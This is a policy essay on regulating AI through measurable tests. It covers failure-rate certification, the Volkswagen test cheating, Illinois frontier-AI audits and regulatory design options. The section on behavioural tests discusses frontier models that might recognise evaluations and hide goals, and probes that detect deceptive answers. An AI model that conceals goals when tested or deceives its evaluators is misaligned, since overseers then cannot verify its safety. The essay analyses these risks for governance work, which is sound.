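Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, would not let companies choose the limit. They argue that AI laws demand acceptable risk without giving it a number. In their framework, a public authority first fixes the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the system must handle. The developer then samples the system's behavior:

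1. It takes an input the system handles correctly, such as a photograph in which a car's software recognizes a pedestrian.
2. It alters the photograph at random within the permitted range, for example by adding glare or scratches on the lens.
3. For each altered version, it records how confident the system is in its likeliest wrong answer.
4. If these figures follow a bell curve, or do so after rescaling, it calculates the chance that the wrong answer would win.
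5. It repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

The system passes if the total, including the margin, is no higher than the authority's limit. Anyone can repeat the test without seeing inside the model, as long as the system reports its confidence.

Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with automatic braking and a limit borrowed from aviation, one failure per billion hours, but they report no test results. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires at least ln(1/*α*) ÷ (2*t*²) samples, where *t* is the margin and *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 photographs, while a margin of one in a billion requires more than two billion billion. The method therefore suits rules that tolerate failures of a few percent much better than it suits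 their braking example.

It also has trouble with language. When testers add typing errors to a language model's input, the model's confidence figures often do not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. The estimate may still be good. In one check it was 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the curve fits. That is reasonable if the narrower range still covers how people use the system, but a developer could also keep narrowing it until the system passed.

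Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in formatting. A chatbot could therefore pass a numerical refusal test like China's and fail it when the same questions are formatted differently.

Levy and Perl are right to separate the choice of limit from the measurement, because engineering cannot determine how many failures the public should accept. Delbianco and colleagues deal better with weak evidence, since their detector can decline to answer. For watermarks, a regulator could combine the two approaches by setting the limits and the edits itself. It would also have to cap the share of inconclusive results, because a detector that never gave an answer would otherwise make no mistakes.

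### How tests fail

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an official test with a clear numerical limit. From the 2009 model year, software in cars sold in the United States detected the laboratory test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position. It ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University published measurements from road tests in 2014, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that a fixed test protocol is not enough.

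*The Law of the Test* (2017), by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jennifer Nash, describes how makers of diesel truck engines in the 1990s built engines that met the limits in the federal test cycle but polluted far more at steady highway speeds. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Coglianese argues that rules demanding results instead of particular methods have wide support but little empirical research behind them. Such rules let companies find cheaper ways to comply, but they depend on the regulator measuring the right thing, because companies have much less reason to do well on anything it doesn't measure.

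Tests can also fail without any cheating. American rules for child-resistant medicine bottles once required testing that adults aged 18 to 45 could open the caps. Many older people could not, and some left the caps off, so the bottles no longer protected children. In 1995 the Consumer Product Safety Commission changed the adult test to people aged 50 to 70. A watermark test that uses only unedited text has the same fault, because it leaves out people who will edit the text.

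The US standards agency, NIST, independently tests face-analysis software by running developers' programs on its own computers, with photographs the developers have not seen. Its 2024 report on software that estimates people's ages covered six products. None was best in all conditions, and errors were usually larger for women's faces. On visa photographs, the lowest average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in a 2014 evaluation. These results would help a legislator who wanted to require online age checks, though age is easier to judge from a posed visa photograph than from a selfie taken in poor light. NIST sets no pass mark, so lawmakers would have to decide how much error to accept.

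Nemecek and colleagues describe other models for watermark testing, such as the one used for cryptographic products. Accredited private laboratories test those products, NIST validates the results, and a public registry lists the products that passed. Watermark auditors could protect the secret key by working on the provider's premises with a limited number of queries. They would test before release, at regular intervals and after any serious failure. Providers often pay for such tests, so they may look for a lenient laboratory. Assigning laboratories at random would remove that choice.

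### What behavioral tests cannot show

Safety tests are hardest to design for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because a model might recognize the test. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden goals and will not escape human control. Most evidence comes from watching how models behave, including when experts try to provoke bad behavior. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model without that property.

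Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that such a model would pass a behavioral test 90% of the time because it usually recognizes tests. Even if harmless models always pass, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. If a model with a hidden goal would always recognize the test, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

The argument is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability and measure bias and some kinds of robustness. Their claim about what governments demand is less secure than their logic, because they reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents but checked only four against the original texts.

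One proposal would have testers examine what happens inside a model. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one experiment the proposal cites, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In the proposed pilot, a company would supply a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model's activity to see whether its behavior changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside tester would repeat all three in a sealed computing environment and publish the outcome, even if the results did not hold up. An independent body would set the minimum scores.

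Seth and Sankarapu consider several objections:

- Aviation and medical regulators rely on tests and probabilities, so AI regulators could too. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the ways an aircraft can fail are better understood, and physics limits them.
- Methods for looking inside models are immature. They agree, and so propose a voluntary pilot. The full version is not yet practical for the largest models.
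- Internal evidence could become another form of theater, because a probe can give repeatable results without tracking anything relevant to safety. They hope that agreement among three methods will make this less likely. If the pilot fails, they want governments to demand narrower claims.
- Testers need better access more than a new kind of evidence. They reply that today's access mostly lets testers observe behavior, and that access alone would not make a model's internals understandable.
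- Companies could instead limit what a model can do, so that it causes little harm even if it has a hidden goal. They see this as a complement, because it answers a different question.

The third objection is the most damaging, and the pilot only partly answers it. Each claim in the pilot must be about something testers can check on a set of examples, such as whether a model refuses to help make biological weapons. A probe might show that this refusal is more than superficial, but no set of examples can establish that a model has no hidden goals of any kind. A law that asked companies to certify the absence of such goals would encourage compliance theater. A better law would require tests for dangerous capabilities and limits on what a model can do, since experts can try to defeat those limits.

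### Illinois's audits from 2028

Auditors in Illinois will soon face these questions. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that large frontier developers must commission an independent audit every year from January 2028. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether they have substantially complied with the act and how good their internal controls are. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

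An auditor can therefore find full compliance at a company whose safety methods do not work. The audit checks whether the company followed the law and its own plan, and a weak plan is easier to follow. But the law does give the auditor something concrete to compare with the company's conduct, and outsiders will be able to read at least part of the result.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work but lets the developer forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Fines reach $1 million for a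 first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, a first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but nobody has settled what those are for frontier AI. Bramwell's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) describes this as ordering an audit from a profession that does not exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem.

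*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides audits into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second requires more confidential information and examines the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but an auditor at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company. Illinois's audit of internal controls seems to call for something close to the second level.

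In just over a year, auditors will need at least:

- an agreed meaning of "substantially complied", so that two auditors would reach similar conclusions about one company;
- a way to check that the company's capability tests were sound, including whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out dangerous abilities;
- secure access to confidential records that still lets auditors keep evidence for their conclusions;
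- a procedure for updating findings between annual audits.

Brundage and colleagues note that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks when a model changes, so they want findings to lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. They also propose a body that would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation. California has begun to build part of this system. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that two laws signed in September create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors.

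The deadline could create the auditing profession, as California's emissions rules did for exhaust testing. It could also create a market for cheap, uninformative audits, as happened in New York City. Illinois could make the better outcome more likely by publishing an audit standard before 2028 and having a second auditor repeat a sample of the first audits.

### Design options

Lawmakers can combine several devices to keep an immature measure from becoming permanent theater. Companies can abuse each of them.

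| Option | Problem it addresses | How companies could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that tighten in stages | A method becomes reliable for some uses before others | Hide progress so that the next stage never starts |
| Independent benchmarks | Companies choose tests they can pass | Tune products to the test, or influence the people who write it |
| Expiry dates | Temporary exemptions and old test results outlast their justification | Stall until the date, then lobby for an extension |
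| Penalties scaled to the measured shortfall | A slightly weak measure and a useless one attract the same fine | Treat the penalty as a fee for not improving |
| Publicly funded research | No company gains enough from solving a problem they all share | Cite unfinished research as a reason to wait |
| Public reporting of failures | Outsiders cannot tell which measures work | Report results only for easy conditions |

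For text watermarks, a first stage could require every provider to run the same test and publish the result, which is possible today. A second stage could set a minimum detection rate for long, lightly edited prose. A third stage, covering paraphrased text, could start when any firm, including a small specialist, showed that it could meet the standard at a reasonable cost. Large providers then could not delay the third stage by keeping their own results poor. They might still buy the specialist and shelve its method, so the law should also set a date for reviewing whether the third stage should start.

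Benchmark writers can make it harder to tune products to the test by keeping some test material secret and replacing it often. Regulators should also buy products anonymously and test those, because a company might submit a better version than the one it sells.

Companies that want to keep an expiring exemption must make the case for renewing it, but they can escape an expiring duty just by waiting. The EU code's open-ended restriction on public access to text detectors would be a good candidate for an expiry date.

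A scaled penalty needs a precise test. Suppose the law requires 90% detection and charges a provider for each percentage point below that. With 200 test texts, a provider whose true rate is 90% could score anywhere from 86% to 94%, so part of the charge would depend on luck. With 10,000 texts, chance would usually move the score by less than one point. The charge per point also has to exceed what a provider saves by not improving. But if no provider can reach 90%, the penalty becomes a tax on producing text, and the legislature should lower the target or pay for research.

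Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research that would make the two highest levels of auditing possible. Funders can make it harder to use that research as an excuse by setting milestones and keeping existing duties in force while the work continues. They should also publish negative results, so that legislators learn when a method has reached a dead end.

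Public reporting can help attackers as well as customers, so a regulator could publish how often a watermark survives each broad type of edit but keep the exact test material secret. It should require the same figures from every provider at the same time, so that no company is at a disadvantage for reporting candidly.
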